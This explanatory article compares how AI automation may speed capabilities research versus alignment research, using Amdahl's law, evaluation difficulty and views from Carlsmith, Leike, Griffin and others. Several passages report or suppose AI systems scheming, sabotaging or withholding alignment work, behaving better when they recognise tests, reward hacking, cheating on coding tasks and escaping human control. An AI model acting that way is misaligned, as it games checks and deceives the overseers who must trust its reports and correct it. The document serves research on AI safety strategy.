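# Whether AI automation speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research

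## What is being compared, and why does the order matter?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to build and study AI systems, for example by writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. The large AI companies now rely on it daily. It can help both capabilities research and alignment research. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and to establish whether they do. Some researchers worry that automation will speed up capabilities research sooner or more than alignment research, and that developers will then build more powerful systems before anyone knows how to make them safe.

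Alignment research also has far fewer people than capabilities research. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, a 2026 article on automating safety work, gives a figure of roughly 100 full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risks in 2018, when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model. By 2025 there were about six times as many, but they were still a small fraction of everyone working on AI.

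### Two kinds of research with a blurred border

Typical capabilities research lowers a language model's error in predicting internet text. Researchers also look for training methods that reach the same performance with less computing power ("compute"), and build scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks.

Alignment research includes training models to deceive their users less often, interpretability (the attempt to understand a model's internal workings), and scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. One oversight method breaks a hard judgement into small pieces that people and AI systems can each handle. Another has AI systems debate in front of a human judge.

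Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, so a well-aligned system can still fail through incompetence. The alignment failure that most complicates automation is scheming, in which an AI system strategically pursues a hidden goal. A scheming system could behave well whenever it expects a test. If its developer assigned it alignment research, it could sabotage the work or hold back its best ideas.

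Much research advances both alignment and capabilities. A chatbot that ignores requests is both misaligned and useless, so a company that trains its model to follow instructions improves both its alignment and its product. The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) listed it among the company's methods for aligning AI, and it also helped make chatbots good enough to sell. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic researcher who has written a series of essays on the alignment problem, argues that commercial incentives should also push developers to improve scalable oversight, because they need it for any task where people struggle to check the output.

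A company's commercial incentive to align its AI systems is strongest for failures that customers notice. The company could still sell a scheming system that behaved well in ordinary use, so a large gap could open between capabilities and alignment. Some writers treat alignment as a precondition for deploying any AI system, which would rule out such a gap only if companies could not sell misaligned systems.

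In *Three types of automated alignment work*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates empirical alignment research (designing and running experiments) from conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it) and direct work (the engineering that makes a particular system more aligned). He argues that the skills an AI system needs for empirical alignment research overlap very heavily with those it needs for capabilities research. He therefore sees little reason to speed up the automation of empirical alignment research, since it should arrive anyway. He counts the design of benchmarks, the standard tests on which experiments try to improve scores, as conceptual work, even though researchers today usually do it alongside the experiments. On his account, a lag is therefore most likely in deciding what to measure.

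### Tasks, hours and progress

Claims about how much AI speeds up research mix three quantities: the share of tasks that AI does, the time it saves a researcher, and the progress speed-up, which is how many times faster a whole field advances with AI help than without it. These quantities can differ several-fold.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of running time from AI agents (AI systems that act over many steps towards a goal) for every workday of human labour. An hour of an agent's time may not be worth an hour of a researcher's, so this ratio doesn't show that AI did three quarters of the work. People also had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

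Even a true share of tasks does not translate directly into time saved. Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's week and AI makes it ten times faster. The same work now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, so the researcher gets through about 1.8 times as much. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the overall gain is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Even if coding took no time, this researcher's output would only double, because the other half of the week's work would remain. Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law.

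More limits apply to a whole field than to one researcher. Experiments need compute, so a team that writes code twice as fast may only start waiting for processors sooner. Each OpenAI researcher ran more experiments in 2026 than before, but the company's compute had also grown, so it is hard to tell how much AI agents contributed. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and agent use.

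METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the size of the discrepancy. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic gave it access to internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff guessed in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR gave the polls very little weight, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The 1.9 figure compares two periods, so it includes every cause of faster progress. METR's uncertain estimate was that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

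### Solved for which systems?

Alignment research and capabilities research share no unit of progress, so their speeds can't be compared directly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) scores a method by the fraction of the gap it closes between a model's starting result on a safety benchmark and a perfect result. Nobody can convert closing half of that gap on a deception benchmark, for example, into points on a capabilities index. Even perfect scores would not show that alignment research had kept up, because benchmarks cover only the failures that people already know how to describe.

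Speed-ups avoid the need for a common unit by comparing each field with its own past pace, but they leave out how far each field still has to go. Suppose that aligning some future system would take twenty more years of research at the old pace, and building it would take six. AI then makes alignment research five times faster and capabilities research only twice as fast. The system arrives after three years, but the means of aligning it takes four, despite alignment's much larger speed-up. If the alignment work had needed only two years at the old pace, it would have been ready in time without any speed-up.

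For safety, the important question is therefore whether researchers solve alignment for a given level of capability before systems reach that level. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) judged most current language models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. These judgements are compatible because a method can work when people can check a system's output and fail when they can't. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is more hopeful, but Transformer quotes him conceding that researchers still do alignment "on easy mode" because today's models are not really superhuman.

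"Solved" also has to include having evidence that the problem is solved. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI counted the arguments that would convince other researchers as part of a solution. A developer that had aligned its next system but could not tell would face the same decision about whether to release it as a developer that had not aligned it.

Jan Wehner, who has forecast which areas of AI research will speed up first, uses two imagined worlds to show why the order matters. In one, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030, and that year brings jumps comparable to those of 2015 to 2025. Alignment research still needs new conceptual insights and lacks clear signals of success, so it doesn't speed up greatly until 2032. In the other world, AI contributes to many areas of research in 2030, and researchers solve key problems in alignment theory and interpretability that year.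 Capabilities progress depends mostly on massive increases in compute, so extra AI labour hardly changes its pace until 2032, after those alignment problems have been solved.

The dates are only illustrative, but at ten times the old pace, a two-year lag would allow twenty years' worth of capabilities progress. Wehner expects most areas of capabilities research to reach a tenfold speed-up first, though he acknowledges that some advance in AI could bring large gains everywhere at nearly the same time, which would make the order matter less.

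### Two feedback loops

Wehner takes the timing of each speed-up in these worlds as given. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops that could produce that timing. In the capabilities loop, people and AI systems build a more capable AI system, which then does more and better work on the next one. In the safety loop, developers safely use AI systems to work on making further systems safe. Carlsmith pictures the outcome as a race between a capability frontier, the most capable system a developer has built, and a safety range, the levels of capability that the developer knows how to handle safely. If the frontier moves beyond that range, the developer has built a system it doesn't know how to handle safely.

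The two loops are linked because a better model can be a better alignment researcher. The capabilities loop therefore supplies the labour for both. But the safety loop has an extra condition, that people can trust the labour they use.

Carlsmith does not require the safety loop to be faster than the capabilities loop. AI labour could widen the safety range through alignment research, but it could also slow the frontier by helping people to measure risk, or to negotiate and verify agreements to hold back. So even if alignment research gains less from AI than capabilities research does, AI-assisted evidence of danger might still persuade developers to wait. He is wary of relying on that because he doubts that the world could sustain a long global pause. If alignment research stays tied to slow and scarce human labour while capabilities research does not, he expects people to run out of time,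 unless the alignment problem turns out to be easy.

Other people reject the safety loop as a starting point because they think AI labour will remain unhelpful or unsafe until humans have made radical progress on alignment themselves. Carlsmith attributes a stronger view to the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing alignment organisation. They think even ordinary human researchers are not good enough, and the world needs a long pause while it finds ways to enhance them. The disagreement is about whether people can get trustworthy alignment work out of AI systems that they have not yet fully aligned. If they cannot, comparing the speed-ups does not matter, because faster output in alignment research would not bring a solution closer.

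### From the alignment MVP to the automated researcher

People have had this worry about using AI to align AI from the beginning. In March 2022 Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed an "alignment MVP" (from the business term "minimum viable product"), an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the work of aligning more capable ones. He argued partly that people often find it easier to recognise a good idea than to produce one, so they could pick the best of many AI proposals. A main drawback he named was that a system similar in design to an alignment MVP might speed up AI progress in general more than it sped up alignment. He answered that machine learning research would become automated anyway, in which case work on the MVP would not change the overall pace.

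*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, an early reply, questioned that answer. It granted that a tool that helped capabilities research more than alignment research could still do net good, depending on which parts of the alignment problem are hard, but its author struggled to see how. The reply also discussed an argument from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that some necessary parts of alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time. If so, alignment research would take at least as long as the slowest of those parts, however quickly AI finished the rest.

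Carlsmith has since defended the idea more fully and defined an alignment MVP more strictly, as an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP first and use its help. They might be able to build the MVP even if they could not build the superintelligence unaided. He also notes that people already assume this route in capabilities research, where hardly anyone expects humans to build superintelligence directly. Using an alignment MVP need not mean handing over control, because people could keep checking its work.

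OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, were to lead a "Superalignment" team that aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then and set a four-year deadline, which falls in mid-2027. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, described the plan as first building a trustworthy automated researcher and then using it to solve the rest of the problem.

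The team lasted less than a year. Both leaders left in May 2024, and Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the company had put too little compute into the problem. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research teams. The episode matters to the comparison because a speed-up depends on what a company spends as well as on what AI can do, since an automated alignment researcher cannot run experiments without compute.

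Both companies kept the aim. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents automation as a way for safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Leike, now at Anthropic, still thinks it is much easier to build an AI system that does alignment research as well as people do, and that they can trust to do it, than to align a superhuman system directly.

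In 2023, OpenAI's stated goal was to build an automated researcher for alignment in particular. It now plans an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would work under human supervision on both alignment and deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems. OpenAI reasons that such a system can also be an alignment researcher. That is true, but how much alignment gains will depend partly on how the company divides the system's time and compute between the two fields. OpenAI also writes that it "cannot assume" progress in alignment and safety will keep pace.

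## Why might capabilities research be easier to automate?

OpenAI plans to build one automated researcher for both capabilities and alignment research, but it could still help capabilities research more. The usual reason for expecting this is that capabilities work is easier for people or programs to evaluate. Capabilities researchers can often test an idea against a metric they care about, while alignment researchers often have to use a proxy and then decide what the result means.

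Carlsmith explains that evaluation matters so much for automation because if developers can score a kind of work, they can train an AI system on the score. In reinforcement learning on code, for instance, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program tests each one, and training makes the kinds of attempt that passed more likely. The developers need a reliable way to score attempts, but they don't need worked solutions. Even without training on the score, they can use it to compare instructions, tools and models and keep whatever works best.

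Both methods go wrong when evaluation is weak. A system may learn to cheat the test, which researchers call reward hacking, or to tell its evaluators what they want to hear, which they call sycophancy. Sometimes people can't judge an output at all. These problems can arise without any scheming by the system. A system capable of excellent alignment research could still produce poor work because its developers could not recognise excellent research well enough to train for it.

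### Two ideas from proposal to verdict

Suppose an AI agent proposes a new way of training language models that should lower their error in predicting text, using the same compute. It writes the code, trains one small model with the change and one without, and measures both models' error on text that neither has seen. If the change lowers the error, the agent repeats the comparison with larger models, because some gains shrink as models grow. The company can then try the change in a full training run, even if its researchers disagree about why it works. If it fails there, the company loses time and money, but the researchers can see the failure in the same error measurement and go back to the old method.

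Now suppose the agent proposes a training method that should make models less deceptive. It writes the code, trains one model with the method and one without, and tests both on a benchmark of situations in which models tend to deceive. The model trained with the new method deceives half as often. The work has gone just as quickly so far, but the benchmark is only a proxy, a measurable substitute for the property that matters. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise this kind of test or to avoid only the deceptions that the benchmark detects. More benchmarks and an examination of the model's internal workings would help, but these are proxies too. The researchers want to know how a more capable successor will behave when it has a real chance to gain by deceiving people, and they have to argue from this indirect evidence to a conclusion.

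*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sorts research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria that experts agree on, while fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a paper's results imply, lack clear criteria. Capabilities and alignment research both include both kinds, but Bowkis and colleagues think fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research, because researchers there must infer from proxies what a deployed system would do.

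Fuzzy tasks can still be automated if people judge them reliably. People can't easily define what makes something a picture of a bus, but they reliably recognise one, so developers can train models on their answers. Automation is harder when human judgement of a task is also systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues say this applies to drawing conclusions from proxies. They add that tasks that seem well defined can involve fuzzy decisions. An agent that tries to provoke a model into misbehaving has to choose which behaviours to look for, how realistic to make the situation and how to interpret an ambiguous response. These choices affect what the experiment can establish, even if the code runs correctly.

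### Three ways to judge research

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. "Number-go-up" research has one clear quantitative measure. In what he calls normal science, people also ask whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret its result and what to test next, but further experiments and mathematics can help settle those questions. People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. Capabilities research and alignment research both include all three kinds.

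| Kind of research | Capabilities example | Alignment example |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | Lowering a model's error in predicting internet text | Lowering the rate of sycophancy or reward hacking on a benchmark |
| Normal science | Finding out why a training method stops helping in larger models | Testing whether an oversight method helps people catch a model's mistakes |
| Conceptual | Drawing up an overall plan for building human-level AI | Working out how future systems might fail, or making the overall case that one is safe |

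In this division, research counts as normal science if researchers have the tools to check it, however much insight it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test its predictions. Research can also change category. Researchers could at first only theorize about AI systems that pretend to be aligned, but they could run experiments once models became capable enough.

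Carlsmith expects evaluation to be hardest in conceptual research because people have struggled to agree on answers there. Physicists and biologists have made clear progress and agree on much of it. Progress has been slower in fields where experiments are harder to run, such as economics and much of neuroscience. Philosophers and futurists still disagree widely about basic questions, so an AI system trained on human judgements of philosophy would learn from a much less reliable signal than one trained on whether code runs.

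Carlsmith leaves open whether conceptual work will be the last to be automated. He found the leading models of 2025 decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and conceptual researchers don't have to wait for experiments to finish. Alignment researchers' views of conceptual work range from nearly irrelevant to almost the only kind that matters. Carlsmith assumes that people will need a good deal more of it to build a safe superintelligence, but he is cautiously optimistic that they can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that experiments cannot check. Even then, somebody would have to weigh many different results together to judge whether the MVP was safe to use, which is partly conceptual work.

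The table could make the two fields look more alike than they are. Capabilities researchers also have conceptual disagreements, for example about what intelligence is, but they can leave most of them unsettled and still build a better model, because they can measure whether it is better. Alignment researchers find it harder to postpone the question of what their measurements mean, because a developer about to release a system that might be scheming needs an answer first.

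### Tests that are unsafe to run

Some alignment questions have a decisive test, but nobody can safely run it. Charlie Griffin, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, described this problem in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on the institute's alignment team. He thinks a key difference between alignment and capabilities research may be whether researchers can try something and learn from the outcome without doing great harm.

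More direct feedback is often less safe to get. A drug company learns most about a new drug by giving it to patients, but if the drug is lethal, those patients may die. Testing the drug on cells in a dish puts no patient at risk, but a drug that works on cells may not work in people. Every field has some options between these extremes, and Griffin argues that those open to capabilities researchers may be much better than those open to alignment researchers.

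He illustrates this with three ways of training an AI system to be economically productive. The developer could reward it for increasing the value of a virtual trading account, where it can lose only imaginary money. A real account would test the system in an actual market but risk real losses. Or the developer could reward it for raising a company's valuation by any legal means, which is close to what a business wants from the system but carries much larger financial and legal risks. The developer can move towards the real goal in small steps and learn something at each one. Even at the last step, a reckless company might survive several failures and learn from them.

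Capabilities developers can also use outcomes such as profits and benchmark scores to judge fuzzy tasks. Nobody has a formula for a good document on company culture, but a company could in principle look at what happens to its profits after adopting one. It is hard to tell in advance whether a research idea is good, but a good capabilities idea eventually improves performance on benchmarks. The signal may be weak and slow to arrive, which Griffin regards as a problem for both capabilities and alignment research.

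For alignment, the corresponding final test would be to deploy a superintelligence that might be misaligned and correct it if it causes a catastrophe, but by then there might be nobody left to correct it. Researchers can use safer proxies, such as asking experts whether a piece of alignment research looks good, but a system trained on that signal could become better at producing research that looks good without being right. Automating capabilities research could also be dangerous, since it could produce a misaligned system. Griffin argues only that the feedback used to improve capabilities is not itself the dangerous part.

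Bowkis and colleagues cite Griffin for this point and explain why mistakes in alignment research matter more than ordinary scientific errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. They gave it up after an 1887 experiment failed to detect it and Einstein published his theory of special relativity in 1905. They could correct the mistake because they were able to keep testing, and it did no serious harm in the meantime. Mistakes are harder to correct in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, researchers might discover a mistake only when it causes the disaster their work was meant to prevent.

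How far this argument applies depends partly on how closely safe systems resemble dangerous ones. Researchers can study real alignment failures in today's models without causing a catastrophe. Griffin notes disagreement over how much such work teaches about systems that are more capable than people. He also asks how gradually capabilities will grow. A reader of his note replied that AI progress has so far been rapid but very continuous, which would mean that each new system differs only a little from one that people have already observed.

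Small steps would help, since a method that was starting to fail might do so visibly while the stakes were still low. But even a small improvement might be enough to let a system escape human control when it couldn't before. The failures seen so far are also a favourable sample because, as Hubinger points out, people could easily verify that those models were misaligned. Researchers have had much less practice with failures that are hard to detect.

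### Showing that a behaviour is absent

Even where testing is safe, alignment researchers often have to prove harder claims. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) contrasts their work with mainstream AI research, in which researchers show what a system can do and usually optimise its average performance. Alignment researchers must show that a system will not do certain things, even when someone tries to make it, and they must limit the worst case.

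A single example can establish that an ability exists. If a model proves a theorem and the proof is correct, the model can prove that theorem. No single example can establish that a model never helps with a serious crime. Some simple statistics show how quickly the burden grows. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each independent test. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* tests is

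(1 − *p*)^*n*.

To be 95% confident that a model's failure rate is below some small rate *r*, researchers need about 3/*r* tests with no failures. For a rate of one in a million, that is about three million tests. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the situations in which the model will be used. If some failures occur only in situations that the tests leave out, running more tests of the same kind won't reveal them.

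An average score can hide rare but serious failures. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time would still misbehave a thousand times a day if it handled a million requests a day. That might be acceptable for many products, but not if one of the failures could be catastrophic. Navaie compares the problem with commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but he warns against copying that figure. Alignment researchers lack the long records of known kinds of failure that aviation engineers have, and they study systems that might behave differently because they are being watched. A scheming model might even pass a test in order to deceive them.

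Navaie treats the two differences as independent because a study can deal with one and neglect the other. Researchers might deliberately look for hazardous behaviour but report only the average result of their attacks, or they might train for the worst case but report only the successes. In a small pilot of ten alignment papers, he found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited an independent replication or outside check of its main claim. He coded the papers alone and didn't compare them with capabilities papers, so the pilot can't show that alignment research is less well checked than capabilities research. It does suggest that alignment researchers often don't meet the standard he sets.

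These differences affect some parts of alignment research more than others. If an AI agent is asked to find one situation in which a model deceives people, a person can check its answer by reading the transcript. Agents could therefore become very good at finding failures, much as they can become good at finding software bugs. But when an agent reports that it found no failures, the model may be safe or the agent may not have searched well enough, and the report would be the same in either case. So automation may produce a growing list of problems in current models without an equally reliable way to tell when the list is complete.

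### Lermen's "asymmetric speedup"

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026), Simon Lermen of MATS Research predicts an "asymmetric speedup", in which automation speeds up capabilities research much more than alignment research. Capabilities researchers have measures that an automated system can optimise, but alignment researchers would have to score properties they still struggle to define, such as honesty or willingness to accept correction.

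Lermen's main example of a good capabilities measure is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that an AI system must fix. The best publicly reported score was around 20% when OpenAI released the set in 2024, and by early 2026 several systems had passed 85%. Lermen thinks models can't easily fake such performance. In February 2026, however, OpenAI published an audit showing that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. Capabilities measures are proxies too, and they can mislead. But people found these flaws by examining the problems and the code, and they can test new models on fresh software problems without endangering anyone.

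Lermen then collects measurements of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that one version of Claude spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in up to 33% of cases. Another group of researchers asked models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92.

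Results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how hard the problem is to measure. The model mentioned possibly being tested in only about 1% of transcripts, but Anthropic's researchers found signs of awareness in 29% using probes, which detect patterns in a model's internal activity. When they suppressed the corresponding pattern, misaligned behaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, increased modestly. So at least some of the model's good behaviour in tests seems to have depended on recognising them. An automated researcher that optimised ordinary test scores could unintentionally make this worse by selecting the training methods that produce models best at spotting tests.

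Lermen also lists questions that alignment researchers have to answer and capabilities researchers mostly don't, such as what it means for a system to be aligned and what it should do when two people with authority over it give it conflicting instructions. He adds that this asymmetry would undermine the use of AI systems to oversee automated research. People would need such overseers because they could not read everything that thousands of automated researchers produce. But they would first have to know that the overseers were reliable and aligned, which is part of what the alignment research was supposed to achieve.

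His counter-evidence is slight. Some areas of alignment do have benchmarks, and he names SAEBench, which scores a technique for breaking down a language model's internal activity into parts that people might understand. But it measures progress in only one area of interpretability and uses a small model. He also cites a 2025 study by Google DeepMind researchers, who tested models for stealth and for awareness of their own situation and did not find concerning levels of either. That result is reassuring about the models they tested but doesn't provide a way to score alignment in later ones.

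Lermen could have said more about the measures that alignment researchers already use, such as rates of sycophancy and reward hacking. Anthropic's automated researchers have worked to improve scores on benchmarks of that kind. He also gives reasons to expect a larger speed-up in capabilities research but no way to calculate whether the difference would be 10% or tenfold.

### How much of the difficulty do the fields share?

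The contrast with alignment research weakens when we consider more than the easiest parts of capabilities research. Carlsmith, who notes that he is not a capabilities researcher, thinks much of it looks like normal science. Researchers need to invent approaches, explain strange results and decide which experiments to run with limited compute. People often call the last skill research taste, and no program can score it immediately. An AI system that lacked it would be of limited help in either field.

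Capabilities and alignment research may both need AI systems that can choose promising research ideas, but this skill may be easier to train for capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can let a system choose among many ideas, test the chosen ones and reward it for the choices that improved performance. This would take a lot of compute and the rewards would come slowly, but the system would learn to pick ideas that make models more capable. Alignment researchers could do the same with a deception benchmark, but the system would learn to pick ideas that improve scores on that benchmark, and those ideas might not make models more honest.

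Alignment researchers can reply that much of their work is also ordinary experimental science, in which they train models, change one thing at a time and compare the results. Carlsmith thinks that evaluating this part of alignment research should be about as hard as evaluating biology or physics, and perhaps no harder than evaluating some capabilities research, so he is fairly optimistic about automating it. But he notes that if the usual first stage of training, on enormous amounts of text, turned out to produce scheming models, researchers might have to repeat that stage many times with different methods. Those experiments could become very expensive, and faster AI labour would not make the compute cheaper.

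This reply narrows the original claim considerably. It gives little reason to expect AI to be worse at running alignment experiments than capabilities experiments. Any lag should appear when researchers choose what to measure and decide how far a result applies to later systems. Cotton-Barratt expects a lag at much the same stages.

Commercial pressure may help even where work is hard to evaluate. Companies want AI systems to design products, choose business strategies and find treatments for cancer, and none of these has a quick, perfect score. Weak evaluation is already a problem in capabilities research too. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. A sycophantic model could also damage a company's plans for building more capable AI by agreeing with its leaders' mistaken ideas. If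 such problems hold back valuable work, companies will spend heavily on solving them, and Carlsmith expects many of the solutions to carry over to alignment. He also points out that the same problems would slow the capabilities loop.

He thinks this reassurance is limited, because evaluation problems in other fields may have lower stakes. A company can profit from an AI system that usually gives good business advice, because it can drop a bad strategy and try another. It has much less reason to pay for the certainty that someone would want before deploying a system that might seize power, so commercial pressure might produce only evaluation methods that are good enough for business.

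Solutions developed in other fields could also arrive too late to help alignment research. Much of capabilities research consists of code and computer experiments, so developers might automate it well before biology or the other sciences. By the time companies had learned to evaluate AI-written biology reliably, capabilities might already have advanced very quickly. Alignment researchers would have lost much of the time they needed, and the AI systems available to help them would be more capable and, in Carlsmith's view, more likely to be scheming.

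Commercial progress on fuzzy tasks can also seem more relevant than it is. Models have become good at writing, but this is weak evidence that they will soon be able to judge whether a set of experiments rules out scheming. Some people expect training on an ever wider range of tasks to produce good judgement in general. Bowkis and colleagues respond that people judge most writing reliably, so developers have had a good signal to train on. They see minimal progress so far on tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong.

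Alignment research would face some obstacles to automation even if alignment could be measured in principle. Carlsmith notes that the field is young, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. AI systems also tend to do best at tasks for which developers have spent a lot of effort building tools and fixing small problems. A company that sells coding assistants does this for programming anyway, and its capabilities researchers benefit immediately. Alignment researchers benefit from the coding tools too, but someone has to decide to fund similar work on the other tasks in alignment research.

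In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one reader argued that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate, however hard people worked on automating alignment research. Even if developers solved the problems common to both, the reader argued, progress in capabilities could ultimately be measured by objective outcomes such as AI revenue, and later perhaps the world's production of chips and electricity. Alignment research would still have to rely on human judgement, which may be faulty. The reader added that capabilities researchers can nearly always recover from a failure and try again.

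If a company's benchmarks kept rising while its systems became less useful, customers would stop paying, and the company would find out that its benchmarks were wrong. It would get no such warning about a scheming system that behaved well in ordinary use, because customers would have no reason to leave. Revenue is still a crude guide to any single research idea, since it arrives late and also depends on prices, marketing and what competitors do.

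## How large a difference in speed would follow?

The size of any gap in speed between the two fields depends mainly on how much of each field's work still takes human time and how long researchers wait for experiments. Human time probably limits alignment research more, while waiting for experiments may limit capabilities research more because that field relies more on large training runs.

### The work that stays slow

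Amdahl's law also gives a first estimate for a whole field:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*),

where *S* is the field's speed-up and *p* and *s* are, as before, the automated share and the speed-up on that share. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI can do 90% of capabilities research and 60% of alignment research, and does it ten times as fast as people. Capabilities research then takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the time it used to, so it goes about 5.3 times as fast. Alignment research takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the time, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast.

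The gap also depends on how fast the AI is at the work it can do:

| Speed-up on the automated share | Capabilities research (*p* = 0.9) | Alignment research (*p* = 0.6) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 | 4 |

While AI gives only modest help, the two fields speed up by similar amounts, even if one can automate much more of its work. So a small gap now would be weak evidence that the gap will stay small. The table also suggests that alignment research would gain more from raising the share of its work that AI can do than from making the AI faster. With AI that works ten times as fast as people, raising that share from 60% to 80% would increase the speed-up from 2.2 to 3.6. Making the AI infinitely fast while the share stayed at 60% would increase it only to 2.5.

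These figures assume that people can use the AI's output without checking it. If they do have to check it, the hours of checking grow with the output. Suppose that work which once took a person one hour now takes *c* hours to check. The formula becomes

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* + *pc*).

If *c* is a quarter, the speed-up in capabilities research falls from 5.3 to 2.4, and in alignment research from 2.2 to 1.6. At the original speed-up of 5.3, a capabilities researcher would need more than a week to check each week's output. Even infinitely fast AI would speed up capabilities research by a factor of only 3.1 and alignment research by 1.8.

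Checking therefore narrows the gap if *c* is the same in both fields, because the field that automates more also has more to check. But alignment work is probably harder to check. If automated tests reduce *c* to 0.05 in capabilities research, while alignment researchers need half an hour to check each hour's worth of automated work, the speed-ups are 4.3 and 1.3. If checking took as long as doing the work, automation would save no time. Researchers could check less, but they would then risk relying on wrong results.

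Amdahl's law treats the automated share as fixed, and a similar limit can appear within capabilities research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a case where training a model needs two processes, and AI helps researchers to make only one of them cheaper. In what they call a growth spurt, progress is fast at first, then stalls once the other process accounts for nearly all the remaining cost. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as in making a finished model run more efficiently, and less in designing new architectures. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Current agents mostly find the easy improvements, which correspond to the low-hanging apples.

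The automated share of research could also keep growing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites indirect evidence that progress can accelerate despite tasks that are hard to automate, if automation advances quickly enough. If so, the gap in speed between capabilities and alignment research would depend on how soon AI could take over the remaining work in each field.

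### Waiting for experiments

A company with unlimited AI researchers would still have to wait for its experiments to run. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that every employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would provide 900 times the original labour, but compute for experiments would grow only at its usual rate.

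The researchers guessed that AI progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. By Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 2 means about half of the work would stay as slow as before, and a speed-up of 20 means about 5% would. The sample was small and biased, since it consisted of five people the interviewers knew professionally, and the interviews took place before coding agents became common. Still, even the highest guess was far below 900.

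They expected small experiments to gain more than large ones. Most of the effort in a small experiment goes into writing the code, which AI can speed up. A large training run mostly uses processor time, and researchers have usually fixed most of the bugs at a smaller scale before starting it.

Automation could favour alignment research because some of its experiments need less compute. Testing whether an oversight method helps people catch mistakes, for example, takes much less than testing a new way to train a leading model from scratch. But a small experiment is useful only if its result carries over to large models, and one interviewee noted that some methods work only at scale. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. Alignment researchers have a similar problem if scheming appears only in the most capable models, since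 experiments on small models could miss it.

AI could also reduce the need for compute by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding. It gave AI models research tasks such as curating training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each model only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments on a single processor. Human experts did the tasks under the same conditions.

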